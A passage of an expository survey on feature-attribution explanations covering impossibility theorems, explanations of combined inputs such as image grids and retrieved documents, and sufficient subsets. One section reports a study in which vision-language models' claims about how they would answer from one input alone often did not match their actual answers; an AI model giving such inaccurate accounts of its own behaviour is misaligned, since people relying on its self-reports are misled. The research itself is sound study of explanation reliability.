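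One exception is a ReLU network with no bias terms (the constants that units add to their weighted sums). In such a network, $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^\top x$ everywhere, and the gradient has both properties. In the version with a baseline, the offset also cancels if the model is linear or if the input and baseline lie in the same region.

Integrated gradients are complete, so they can't be weakly dependent. The inputs $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.9)$ both lie in the flat region of the three-unit network, but their scores are about $(0.82, 0.18)$ and $(0.18, 0.82)$. Srinivas and Fleuret give a more troubling example, a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(4, 4)$ at $(2, 2)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The higher score goes to $x_2$ at the first point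 and to $x_1$ at the last, although the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at all three points.

However, both sets of scores are correct as contributions. Weak dependence is a suitable requirement for scores that report rates of change, but a strange one for scores that report contributions. A linear model has only one region, so weak dependence would require the same scores for someone who put all their money into the first investment and someone who put it all into the second. The theorem also doesn't count against stability in the Lipschitz sense. When the input moves from $(0.9, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.9)$, integrated gradients move only 0.91 times as far.

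Srinivas and Fleuret's own answer is to report more numbers. For a ReLU network with bias terms $b$, the output divides exactly into

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x)^\top b.$$

The full-gradient representation consists of the input gradient and an attribution for each bias, which is the bias's value times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. The gradient and the attributions are constant within a region, and together with the input they determine the output. In the three-unit network, the only bias is the $-1$ in $h_3$. Above the border, its attribution is $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$ and the input gradient is $(0, 0)$, so the bias accounts for the whole output of 1. Below the border, the bias's attribution is 0 and the input gradient is $(1, 1)$.

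Full-gradients resemble OpenBox, which also reports the gradient and the offset, but they divide the offset among the units and so depend on the architecture. The single-unit network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ has two biases, whose attributions below the border are 1 and $-1$, while the three-unit network has one bias, whose attribution there is 0. Full-gradients therefore violate implementation invariance, which is an advantage if an explanation should match the steps of the computation. But they don't show which input was responsible for the output of 1 in the flat region.

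Srinivas and Fleuret make a heatmap by resizing the bias attributions of each convolutional layer to the size of the image, taking absolute values and adding everything up. The resulting heatmap, FullGrad, again has one score per pixel, so the theorem applies to it, as they note. On ImageNet, deleting the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than deleting those ranked lowest by gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. When the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, FullGrad worked better without the absolute values, because the sign of the evidence mattered. They advise choosing the processing to suit the application.

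For smooth models, the conflict between completeness and stability fades as the model approaches a linear one. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any attribution with completeness, linearity and the zero-score half of sensitivity has the form

$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}, \qquad \|\text{remainder}\| \le \tfrac{1}{2} L_x\, d\, M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $x_0$ is any fixed point, $M$ is the largest curvature of the model and $L_x$ limits how much the scores at $x$ can change when the model's outputs change. Using the same $x_0$ for two nearby inputs shows that their scores can differ only slightly if $M$ is small. Shapley values with a fixed baseline have a finite $L_x$. Integrated gradients do not: for the function $\sin(k(x_1 - x_2))$, which never exceeds 1, their scores at $(1, 1)$ are $k$ and $-k$.

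### Advice that has to jump

An applicant who has been refused a loan may want to know which changes would lead to a different decision. The literature calls this recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat the list of scores as a direction in which to change the features. The applicant can move a distance of at most $\delta$ and is satisfied if the change is worth at least $\tau$ to them. With $T(x)$ for the set of reachable points that satisfy them, an attribution is "recourse sensitive" if

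$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and } y \in T(x)$$

whenever $T(x)$ is not empty. This is a generous definition, because any direction that works will do and the length of the arrow doesn't matter. Their definition of robustness is generous too, since they ask only that $\phi$ be continuous, with no limit on how fast it changes.

They prove that for any such goal there is a continuous model on which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The premises are mild: the value of a change depends only on the model's outputs before and after it, for some pair of outputs the change is good enough but staying put is not, and the applicant can move freely along some line segment longer than $\delta$.

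The conflict arises even in the one-feature model $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change $x$ by at most 1.

| Position of $x$ | Moves that work | Score required |
|---|---|---|
| Below $-0.25$ | Left only | Negative |
| From $-0.25$ to $0.25$ | Left or right | Anything except zero |
| Above $0.25$ | Right only | Positive |

A continuous score that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, even though moving either way would work. Fokkema and colleagues show that in one dimension, leaving aside users who are already satisfied, an attribution can be both stable and faithful exactly when each input where at least one direction works can be assigned a working direction, left or right, so that the two groups never touch.

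SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for this model, which fails only at $x = 0$. One of their examples, an automatic check of passport-style photographs, shows that such a failure can matter. The check accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, although the check would have accepted the picture with a darker background.

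Integrated gradients can fail much more widely. For $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, the score is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. A user at $x > \delta$ who wants to lower the output has to move right, but the score points left. The score is negative because the feature has lowered the output relative to the baseline, but it doesn't show whether lowering the feature would lower the output further.

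Methods that point to the nearest satisfactory input always provide recourse, so their advice must sometimes change abruptly. Suppose the desired class is everything outside a circle. At the centre, every direction is equally good, and nearby users on opposite sides of it get opposite advice. In such cases, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse. But if the satisfactory inputs form a convex set, the nearest one is always unique and the advice changes continuously. The three-unit network has such a set when a user wants an output of at least 0.8. At $(0.3, 0.4)$ the advice is to add 0.05 to each feature, and nearby inputs get similar advice.

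They also suggest a way around the problem for other models: return the set of all directions that work. For $x^2$, the explanation would change from "left" to "left or right" to "right" as $x$ increases. One option still appears suddenly at $-0.25$ and another disappears at $0.25$, so the explanation isn't continuous in every sense, but any two inputs no more than 0.5 apart share at least one option. With sets, agreement can mean having an option in common, which is easier to guarantee than nearly equal scores.

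### What complete scores leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, a large positive score doesn't in general imply that raising the feature would raise the output. Here "linear" means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

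If a model depends on a single feature, these two properties require that feature's score to be $f(x) - f(x')$. The score depends on the model's output at the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$, not on how the output changes near $x$. The table compares three models at $x = 0.5$ with a baseline of 0.

| Model | Score | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4x$ | 0.2 | Output rises |
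| $\min(x,\ 0.45 - 0.5x)$ | 0.2 | Output falls |
| $\max(0.1,\ 0.4x)$ | 0.1 | Output rises, exactly as in the first model |

The first two have the same score but respond in opposite ways, while the first and third behave identically near the input but have different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this by proving that, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and that number as its score for the feature. Their proof requires the baseline to put some weight outside the neighbourhood, and the class of possible models to contain simple piecewise-linear extensions of the local behaviour, as the class of ordinary ReLU networks does.

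It follows that no test based on the scores can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. If sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case success rates on models of each kind, then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

which a coin toss achieves without any scores at all.

This is a worst case over all models in the class, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets and tested whether attributions could show if increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better, but on images no method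 clearly beat chance. The image test is hard because it concerns single pixels, which usually have very little effect.

These results show that completeness is a limited guarantee. It ensures that inputs with nearly equal attribution scores have nearly equal outputs, but not that the model responds in the same way when either input is changed.

The gradient does better on very local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Their proposition uses one neighbourhood size for all differentiable models, but the size has to depend on the model, because a model can be flat at the input and steep just beyond it.

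Their more general solution is to define the question first and then query the model directly. To find out whether lowering $x_1$ by 0.3 matters at $(0.9, 0.2)$, one can compute $f(0.6, 0.2) = 0.8$, which is 0.2 below the original output. That answer is exact, but it covers only that change.

### Rankings that change with retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, states that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The paper calls a ranking faithful if it matches a given model's importance scores, stable if it is the same for every model that retraining might produce, and complete if it has no ties. The scores are typically SHAP values averaged over a dataset, so the ranking describes a whole model and not one prediction.

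Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data. Then $\min(1, 2x_1)$ and $\min(1, 2x_2)$ make the same predictions on that data, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. At $(0.3, 0.3)$ the first model's scores are $(0.6, 0)$ and the second's are $(0, 0.6)$. Any fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other is wrong for one of the models.

This is the entire proof, so the result depends on its premise that retraining produces models with opposite rankings. Caraker and colleagues argue that it will if the features are interchangeable and the training procedure is random and has no built-in preference between them. Correlation alone is not enough. In a dataset of consumer loans, none of the three correlated pairs of features changed order, because the features in each pair differed in importance. When the researchers turned off random sampling in XGBoost, a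 program for training boosted decision trees, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

They also report this instability in 52 of 77 public datasets (68 percent). For each dataset, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds and looked at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if the less common order of any such pair occurred in more than 10 percent of the models, or at least 3 of the 20.

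A dataset counts toward the 68 percent even if only one pair of unimportant features meets the criterion, so the figure doesn't support the introduction's suggestion that the most important feature changes in 68 percent of datasets. The criterion is much easier to meet when there are more pairs, and the rate rises from 35 percent of datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93 percent of the rest.

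Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will miss many unstable pairs. By their own calculation, a pair whose true rate is exactly 10 percent has a 32 percent chance of being detected. (They also give a figure of about 60 percent, but that is for a true rate of 15 percent.) But the test can also flag stable pairs as unstable, and this becomes likely when there are many pairs. A pair with a true rate of 5 percent, which should count as stable, has a 7.5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. With 30 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 90 percent. The survey is good evidence that some rankings change in many datasets, but it doesn't show how often the changes matter.

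*Signal or noise?* compares attribution maps for individual predictions across electrocardiogram classifiers trained with different random seeds. The maps had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well. The paper treats this as a departure from implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that give the same output on every input, which networks of similar accuracy need not do.

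Caraker and colleagues address this by averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small to trust. In the example above, the average of $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6)$ is $(0.3, 0.3)$. This is a sensible summary of what the data support, since they don't favour either feature, but it is wrong as a description of either model. Someone who has to explain one deployed model's decision still needs that model's own scores.

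### Explanations that claim less

Each proof finds two cases that no single answer can serve. Srinivas and Fleuret consider two linear functions with the same scores, Bilodeau and colleagues two models that respond differently, Fokkema and colleagues users who need opposite advice, and Caraker and colleagues two equally good models. The theorems of Srinivas and Fleuret and of Fokkema and colleagues restrict how explanations may vary between inputs, while the other two compare different models. All four rule out a general guarantee that one list of scores, or one ranking, can answer several questions at once, but none shows that stability and faithfulness conflict on every model.

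Giving a set of answers, such as "left or right" or a tie between two features, avoids some of these conflicts. But a set can be perfectly stable and useless, just as a constant explanation can. Examples are the set of all directions and a ranking in which every feature ties. A set is informative only if it excludes some answers, so any measure of agreement between sets needs to account for their size.

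Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and adds a positive result for group scores. It contrasts this with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which it describes as being about highly nonlinear models, although their counterexamples need only a few linear pieces. In the three-unit network, a single score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ together is 1 at both $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.9)$, so the two explanations agree exactly and are complete, but they no longer show how much each feature contributed. With only two features, the group score is the output, so grouping is useful only when some features remain outside the group.

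An explanation can also include the conditions under which it applies. "Wherever $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1, the output is 1" is true of every input it covers, and $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.9)$ can share it. A different explanation is still needed past the border, but since this one gives the border's location, a reader can see how close an input is to it. Such an explanation can be too narrow. If it covers only a single input, it is always true of the model, but no other input can share it.

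## What should happen to explanations when inputs are combined?

A combined input, such as a grid of photographs or two texts joined end to end, is made from other inputs. Whether its explanation should repeat the explanations of its parts depends on how the model combines them.

### When the explanations simply join

The clearest case is a model that adds up the contributions of the parts. Suppose the features divide into two groups, $a$ and $b$, and

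$$f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b).$$

Let feature $i$ belong to $a$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to this feature involves only $g$. On the straight line from the baseline $(a', b')$ to $(a, b)$, the features in $a$ travel from $a'$ to $a$, just as they would without $b$. Integrated gradients therefore give

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f; a, b) = (a_i - a'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i(g; a).$$

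With Shapley values, adding feature $i$ changes $g$ but not $h$, by an amount that depends only on which features of $a$ are already present. Across all orderings of the inputs, the features of $a$ appear in each relative order equally often, so the average change is the Shapley value for $g$ alone. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, list the axioms behind this result. Linearity splits the score of feature $i$ into a score for $g$ and a score for $h$, and the score for $h$ is zero because the feature adds nothing to $h$.

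The explanation of the combined input then consists of the two separate explanations. In the three-unit network, the inputs $(0.3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4)$ have the scores $(0.3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.4)$, and $(0.3, 0.4)$ has the scores $(0.3, 0.4)$. The separate and combined explanations have to use the same baselines. If the explanation of $(0.3, 0)$ used a baseline of 0.1 for $x_1$, then $x_1$ would score 0.2 alone and 0.3 in the combined input.

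Some methods fail even in this simple case. RISE scores a feature by the average output over random masks that keep it. If each mask keeps each feature with probability 1/2, then at $(0.3, 0)$ the second feature scores 0.15, although it is absent. Gevaert and Saeys object to a similar rule in a game with three players. One player adds exactly 1 to any group and scores 4.25. If another player starts adding 3 more to every group they join, the first player's score rises to 5.75.

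Whether a model is additive can also depend on which output one explains. Suppose two passages each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. For the logit, each passage scores 2, whether alone or joined with the other. For the probability $1/(1 + e^{-\text{logit}})$, one passage raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, but the two together raise it only to 0.98, so each passage scores 0.38 alone and 0.24 in the joined text.

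### OR and AND

In the three-unit network, the contributions stop adding up when the inputs sum to more than 1. At $(1, 0)$ the output is 1, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values give all of it to $x_1$. At $(0, 1)$ they give all of it to $x_2$. Reusing these scores at $(1, 1)$ would give a total of 2, but the output there is 1. A complete attribution must therefore give at least one feature less than it received alone.

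Both methods give $(0.5, 0.5)$, integrated gradients because the output rises only over the first half of the line from the baseline, and Shapley values because each feature contributes 1 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second.

When each input is 0 or 1, this network computes a logical OR, since either feature alone is enough for an output of 1. Its third unit by itself computes an AND, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

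| At $(1, 1)$ | OR: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Interaction | $-1$ | 1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases. The gradient and occlusion do, but their scores sum to 0 or 2 instead of 1. The last row contains the missing information. Gevaert and Saeys define the interaction of two features as

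$$v(\{1, 2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}),$$

where $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ present, minus the output at the baseline. A negative interaction means that the features partly duplicate each other, and a positive one means that they achieve more together than separately.

The same idea works for larger groups. Every set of features $T$ has a term

$$d(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |R|}\, v(R),$$

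and the output for any set $S$ is the sum of the terms for all its subsets. Shapley values divide each term equally among the features in it. When one combines $a$ and $b$, the score of a feature $i$ in $a$ therefore becomes

$$\phi_i(a, b) = \phi_i(a, b') + \sum_{T} \frac{d(T)}{|T|},$$

where the sum covers the sets that contain $i$ and at least one feature of $b$. The first term is the feature's score when $b$ is at its baseline. At $(1, 1)$ the formula gives $1 - 1/2$ for OR and $0 + 1/2$ for AND.

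Integrated gradients do not always divide an interaction equally. Gevaert and Saeys discuss the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 2)$. Alone, the features would score 1 and 2, and their interaction is $-1$. Shapley values split the interaction equally, giving $(0.5, 1.5)$. Integrated gradients give $(0, 2)$ because $x_2$ is the larger feature all along the line from the baseline to the input.

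The individual terms $d(T)$ agree better than the scores do. Each term depends only on the baseline and the values of the features in $T$, so combining $a$ with another input adds new terms without changing those that involve only features of $a$. But $d$ features have $2^d - 1$ terms, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a billion terms for pairs of pixels alone.

Practical versions score only small groups of inputs. For the OR case, the Shapley-Taylor index for pairs gives each input 1 and the pair $-1$, so the three scores sum to the output. The Shapley interaction index keeps the individual scores at 0.5 and gives the $-1$ separately. Neither is an input attribution in the usual sense, because a heatmap can't show a score that belongs to two pixels jointly.

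### Grids of images

Researchers have used combined inputs to test attribution methods on real networks. In the grid pointing game, they arrange $n \times n$ photographs of different classes in a grid and explain the output for one of those classes. The localization score for that class's photograph is the share of all positive attribution that falls on it:

$$L = \frac{P_{\text{cell}}}{P_{\text{grid}}},$$

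where $P_{\text{cell}}$ is the sum of the positive scores in the photograph's cell and $P_{\text{grid}}$ is the sum of all positive scores in the grid. The score is 1 if all of it falls on the right photograph and $1/n^2$ if it is spread evenly.

This test assumes that the other photographs give the network no evidence for the class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) shows that this assumption can fail, using a grid that contains dogs of two species. The network classifies each dog correctly by itself, but in the grid, occlusion attributes the output for one dog's class to both dogs. Occlusion measures actual changes in the output, so the second dog does affect it. A low localization score may therefore mean that the attribution method is wrong, or that it correctly shows the network using the wrong photograph.

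Rao and colleagues remove this ambiguity by changing the network. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The output for one photograph then depends on that photograph alone, which is the additive case where the other cells contribute zero, so any attribution outside its cell must be wrong. Replacing the other photographs with a blank baseline would not give the same guarantee, because a network can react to the shape and position of a blank patch.

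Rao and colleagues ran the tests on $2 \times 2$ grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. In the DiFull grids, the top-left and bottom-right photographs belonged to the same class. A method that highlights anything resembling the class would therefore highlight both, although only one can affect the output being explained.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports results for deeper networks, with 2,000 attributions per method in each setting. Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients localized almost perfectly in DiFull, and occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM, applied at the last convolutional layer, did worse in DiFull than on ordinary grids because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class.

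The reason is that Grad-CAM averages the gradient of each activation map over all positions, then multiplies the whole map by that average. Suppose a map responds equally to both photographs of the class, and the gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three. Every cell is then weighted by the average, 1/4, so both photographs get the same score and the localization score is 1/2. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average over positions, avoids the problem. RISE did badly in every setting. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, which spread credit to irrelevant pixels that happen to share a mask with relevant ones.

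Passing DiFull is much weaker evidence than failing it. The gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, so any method that multiplies by the gradient passes, even if its scores inside the right cell are random. The localization score also doesn't compare the attributions inside the cell with those for the same photograph explained alone. In this setting, the two should be identical if the baseline is the same.

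On ordinary grids, the same gradient-based methods did poorly when applied to the pixels, with positive scores nearly as likely outside the right cell as inside it. This is partly because the measure ignores negative scores. If a cell contains equally many scores of 1 and $-1$, they sum to zero, but the measure still counts all the positive ones. When Rao and colleagues blurred the maps from integrated gradients so that neighbouring positive and negative scores could cancel, the maps localized better on one network than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur window was 257 pixels wide, wider than a single cell of the 448-pixel grid. The total score in a region was therefore informative even though the scores of single pixels looked like noise.

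The choice of layer also affects how well a method localizes. Grad-CAM usually explains only the classifier on top of the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at that layer, both localized about as well as Grad-CAM across seven networks.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network by a set of rules, had the best localization overall, but its results depended heavily on how much extra weight the rules gave to positive contributions. LRP also violates implementation invariance. Rao and colleagues point out that one could build a network with identical outputs in which LRP gives scores to disconnected cells, so its success in DiFull depends partly on how the network is implemented.

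*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) proposes a similar test for text, using hybrid documents to evaluate explanations of language-processing networks. The same uncertainty arises as with ordinary grids, because a network that reads the whole document may use a word in one passage as evidence about the topic of another.

### Features from other inputs

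Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset of combined images called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Networks trained on these images reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost all their predictions unchanged. An explanation of what contributed to the prediction should therefore highlight the digit. But the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks.

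Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features, which they called feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and little of the pattern. On the original dataset, the gradients of networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues leave the reason for this open.

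They also prove a version of this result for simplified data. Each input consists of several blocks, and the informative one is always somewhere in the first half. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that, for every input, is the same size on every block in the first half and zero on the rest. Ranking blocks by gradient size is therefore perfectly stable but never reveals which block was informative. In an experiment with ten features, five of them potentially informative, a trained network with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern.

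In that experiment, each input had only one nonzero feature, equal to 1 or $-1$ depending on the class. The sum of the five features that can carry the signal classifies every such input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five. This gradient is right as a rate of change, because the model would respond to a signal in any of the five. Gradient times input gives the whole score to the feature that carries the signal. The leakage is therefore a fault only if one reads the gradient as a contribution. In BlockMNIST itself, multiplying by the input would not remove all the leakage, because the pattern contains nonzero pixels.

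BlockMNIST supports a weaker conclusion than DiFull because nothing in the network prevents the pattern from affecting the output. The pattern could change the logit without changing the predicted class. The fixed-position version is still good evidence for leakage, since it changes only where the informative block can appear.

### Two inputs to a vision-language model

With only two inputs, researchers can run the model on each one separately and on both together. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) did this in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* with ten vision-language models, which accept both text and images. Eight were open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

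Javadov and colleagues sorted each joint answer by which inputs reproduced it alone. If both did, they labelled the answer "either sufficed", which resembles the OR case. If neither did, they labelled it "both needed". The remaining answers depended on one particular input. The researchers also gave the models both inputs, asked what they would have answered from each one alone, and applied the same rule to those claims.

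One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two mathematical tasks were to decide whether a function is even, odd or neither, and to find the maximum flow through a network. Each mathematical problem appeared as both text and an image containing the same information. Another task was to answer questions about driving scenes, using six camera views split into two groups of three. The table gives percentages pooled over the ten models.

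| Task | Either sufficed: model's claim | Either sufficed: observed | Both needed: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 28.6 | 19.6 | 38.0 |
| Function parity | 92.6 | 80.9 | 0.2 |
| Maximum flow | 88.3 | 54.6 | 10.9 |
| Driving scenes | 41.3 | 59.3 | 4.9 |

The maximum-flow result is a reason not to decide from the data alone what an explanation should look like. The text and the image contain the same information, yet either one was enough on its own for only about half the answers. The models could not read the two forms equally well, so an explanation that treated them as interchangeable would be wrong about the model, even though it described the problem correctly.

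However, "both needed" is a broader category than AND, so the sorting alone doesn't show whether the inputs interact. Suppose the plot summary alone leads to "comedy", the poster alone to "romance", and the two together to both genres. Neither input reproduces the joint answer, but each contributes its own genre independently, as in the additive case. The three-unit network at $(0.3, 0.4)$ would also count as "both needed", because its outputs are 0.3 and 0.4 for the separate inputs and 0.7 for the combined one.

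The models' claims were a poor substitute for running the models. For films, they labeled both inputs as necessary in only 14.3 percent of cases. In another test, a model saw only one input and predicted its answer with the other one restored. On the film task, the median model and condition predicted a change in 9.6 percent of cases, while the answer changed in 70.1 percent. Requiring the lists of genres to match exactly explains little of this gap, since the answer still changed in 62.9 percent of cases under a looser rule. Javadov and colleagues caution that asking for a self-explanation can change the answer, but the gap remained when they used the same prompt for both sides of the comparison.

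### Several documents in one context

When a language model answers a question from a set of retrieved documents, one way to estimate which documents the answer came from is to treat them as features and compute their Shapley values. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) does this for each word or word fragment of the answer. The calculation requires answers from many subsets of the documents, so it is practical only for a few documents. One step also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

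When documents overlap, each can get a low attribution even if the fact they share is important. This is an OR case: if ten documents state the same decisive fact and any one of them is enough, each has a Shapley value of one tenth of the fact's contribution. Occlusion gives each document zero, because removing any single one changes nothing.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the scores to shorten the context. This can remove the wrong documents when some are duplicates, because duplicates split the credit. Suppose either of two duplicate documents contributes 1, having both adds nothing more, and a third independently contributes 0.6. Their Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Keeping only the highest-scoring document leaves a contribution of 0.6, although keeping either duplicate would have left 1. One could detect the problem from the interaction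 term between the duplicates, which is $-1$.

Chen and colleagues avoid much of the computation by using a small network with 3 million parameters, which works on numerical summaries of the sentences. The scores are faithful to the language model only as far as the small network predicts how the language model uses its context. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also aim to reduce computation. They identify the important sentences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a method of this kind compares the model's response with and without one sentence, it has the same weakness as occlusion, because two sentences that repeat the same fact can both score close to zero.

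### Combining explanations instead of inputs

Wolf and colleagues define the intersection and union of two explanations of the same input. They first rewrite the explanations, without losing information, as $(e_1, u)$ and $(e_2, u)$. Both explanations share $u$, while $e_1$ carries almost no information about the second explanation and $e_2$ almost none about the first. The intersection is $u$ and the union is $(e_1, u, e_2)$. For example, suppose one explanation shows whether "great" and "slow" occur in a review, and another shows whether "slow" and "long" occur. If the words occur independently, the intersection shows only whether "slow" occurs, and the union shows whether each of the three words occurs.

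If a reader can recover the prediction from one of two explanations, they can also recover it from the union, which contains everything in both. This guarantee is easy to meet because it holds even if the other explanation is useless.

The intersection is more difficult. Wolf and colleagues state a bound on how often a reader would mispredict the output from the intersection $u$. They assume that the first explanation reveals the prediction and that the second is complete in their sense, meaning that information independent of it is of little use for predicting the output. The AND case violates this bound. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin tosses, and let the prediction be 1 only if both are 1. The first explanation reports both tosses and the second reports only $x_2$, so the intersection is $x_2$. Nothing independent of $x_2$ predicts the output with an error rate below 25%,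 so the theorem implies that a reader who knows $x_2$ can predict it with an error rate of at most about 24%. But the lowest error rate such a reader can achieve is 25%.

The difference is small, but it shows that a step in the proof is wrong. That step assumes that $u$ can't become more informative about the prediction once $e_1$ is known. Here, $x_2$ carries 0.31 bits of information about the prediction by itself and 0.5 bits once $x_1$ is known. Wolf and colleagues leave the practical use of both operations to future research.

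## Do explanations agree better when they name a sufficient subset of the input?

In the three-unit network, the score that integrated gradients and Shapley values give $x_1$ falls from 1 at $(1, 0)$ to 1/2 at $(1, 1)$. Yet at both inputs, $x_1 = 1$ is enough to make the output 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. A sufficient subset is a set of features whose values fix the prediction in this way, either exactly or with high probability. It doesn't specify how much each feature contributed.

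### How other inputs inherit a subset

Write $x_S$ for the values that an input $x$ has on the features in $S$. The subset $S$ is exactly sufficient for $x$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every permitted input } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S.$$

If $S$ is sufficient for $x$ and $y$ shares $x$'s values on $S$, then $f(y) = f(x)$. Any input that shares $y$'s values on $S$ also shares $x$'s, so it also receives the prediction $f(x) = f(y)$. Therefore $S$ is sufficient for $y$ too. This holds even if the model isn't smooth or the two inputs are far apart.

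However, inheritance guarantees only that the old explanation is still valid, and an explainer may return a different one for the new input. At $(1, 1)$, $x_2 = 1$ is also enough for an output of 1, so an explainer might name $x_2$ instead.

Subsets can also change abruptly. Suppose the model's decision is "yes" when $f$ is at least 0.9.

| Input | Smallest sufficient subsets for "yes" |
|---|---|
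| $(0.95, 0.5)$ | $x_1$ |
| $(0.85, 0.5)$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together |
| $(0.95, 0.95)$ | either $x_1$ or $x_2$ |

At $(0.85, 0.5)$, $x_1$ isn't enough on its own, because setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower the output to 0.85. The subset changes abruptly as $x_1$ crosses 0.9, even though the decision stays the same. Between $(0.91, 0.5)$ and $(0.89, 0.5)$, the integrated gradients attribution moves a distance of only about 0.007. For a "no", neither feature is enough on its own, because the other could rise to 1, so the subset always contains both.

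Another problem is that exact values of continuous features, such as $x_1 = 0.95$, rarely recur. More inputs can share a rule that gives a range. The rule "$x_1$ is at least 0.9" guarantees a "yes" and covers a tenth of the permitted inputs. "Both features are at least 0.45" covers 30 percent, the most that any exception-free rule with one lower limit per feature can cover. But the decision is "yes" for about 60 percent of the permitted inputs, so no single rule of this form explains them all.

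### Rules with a few exceptions

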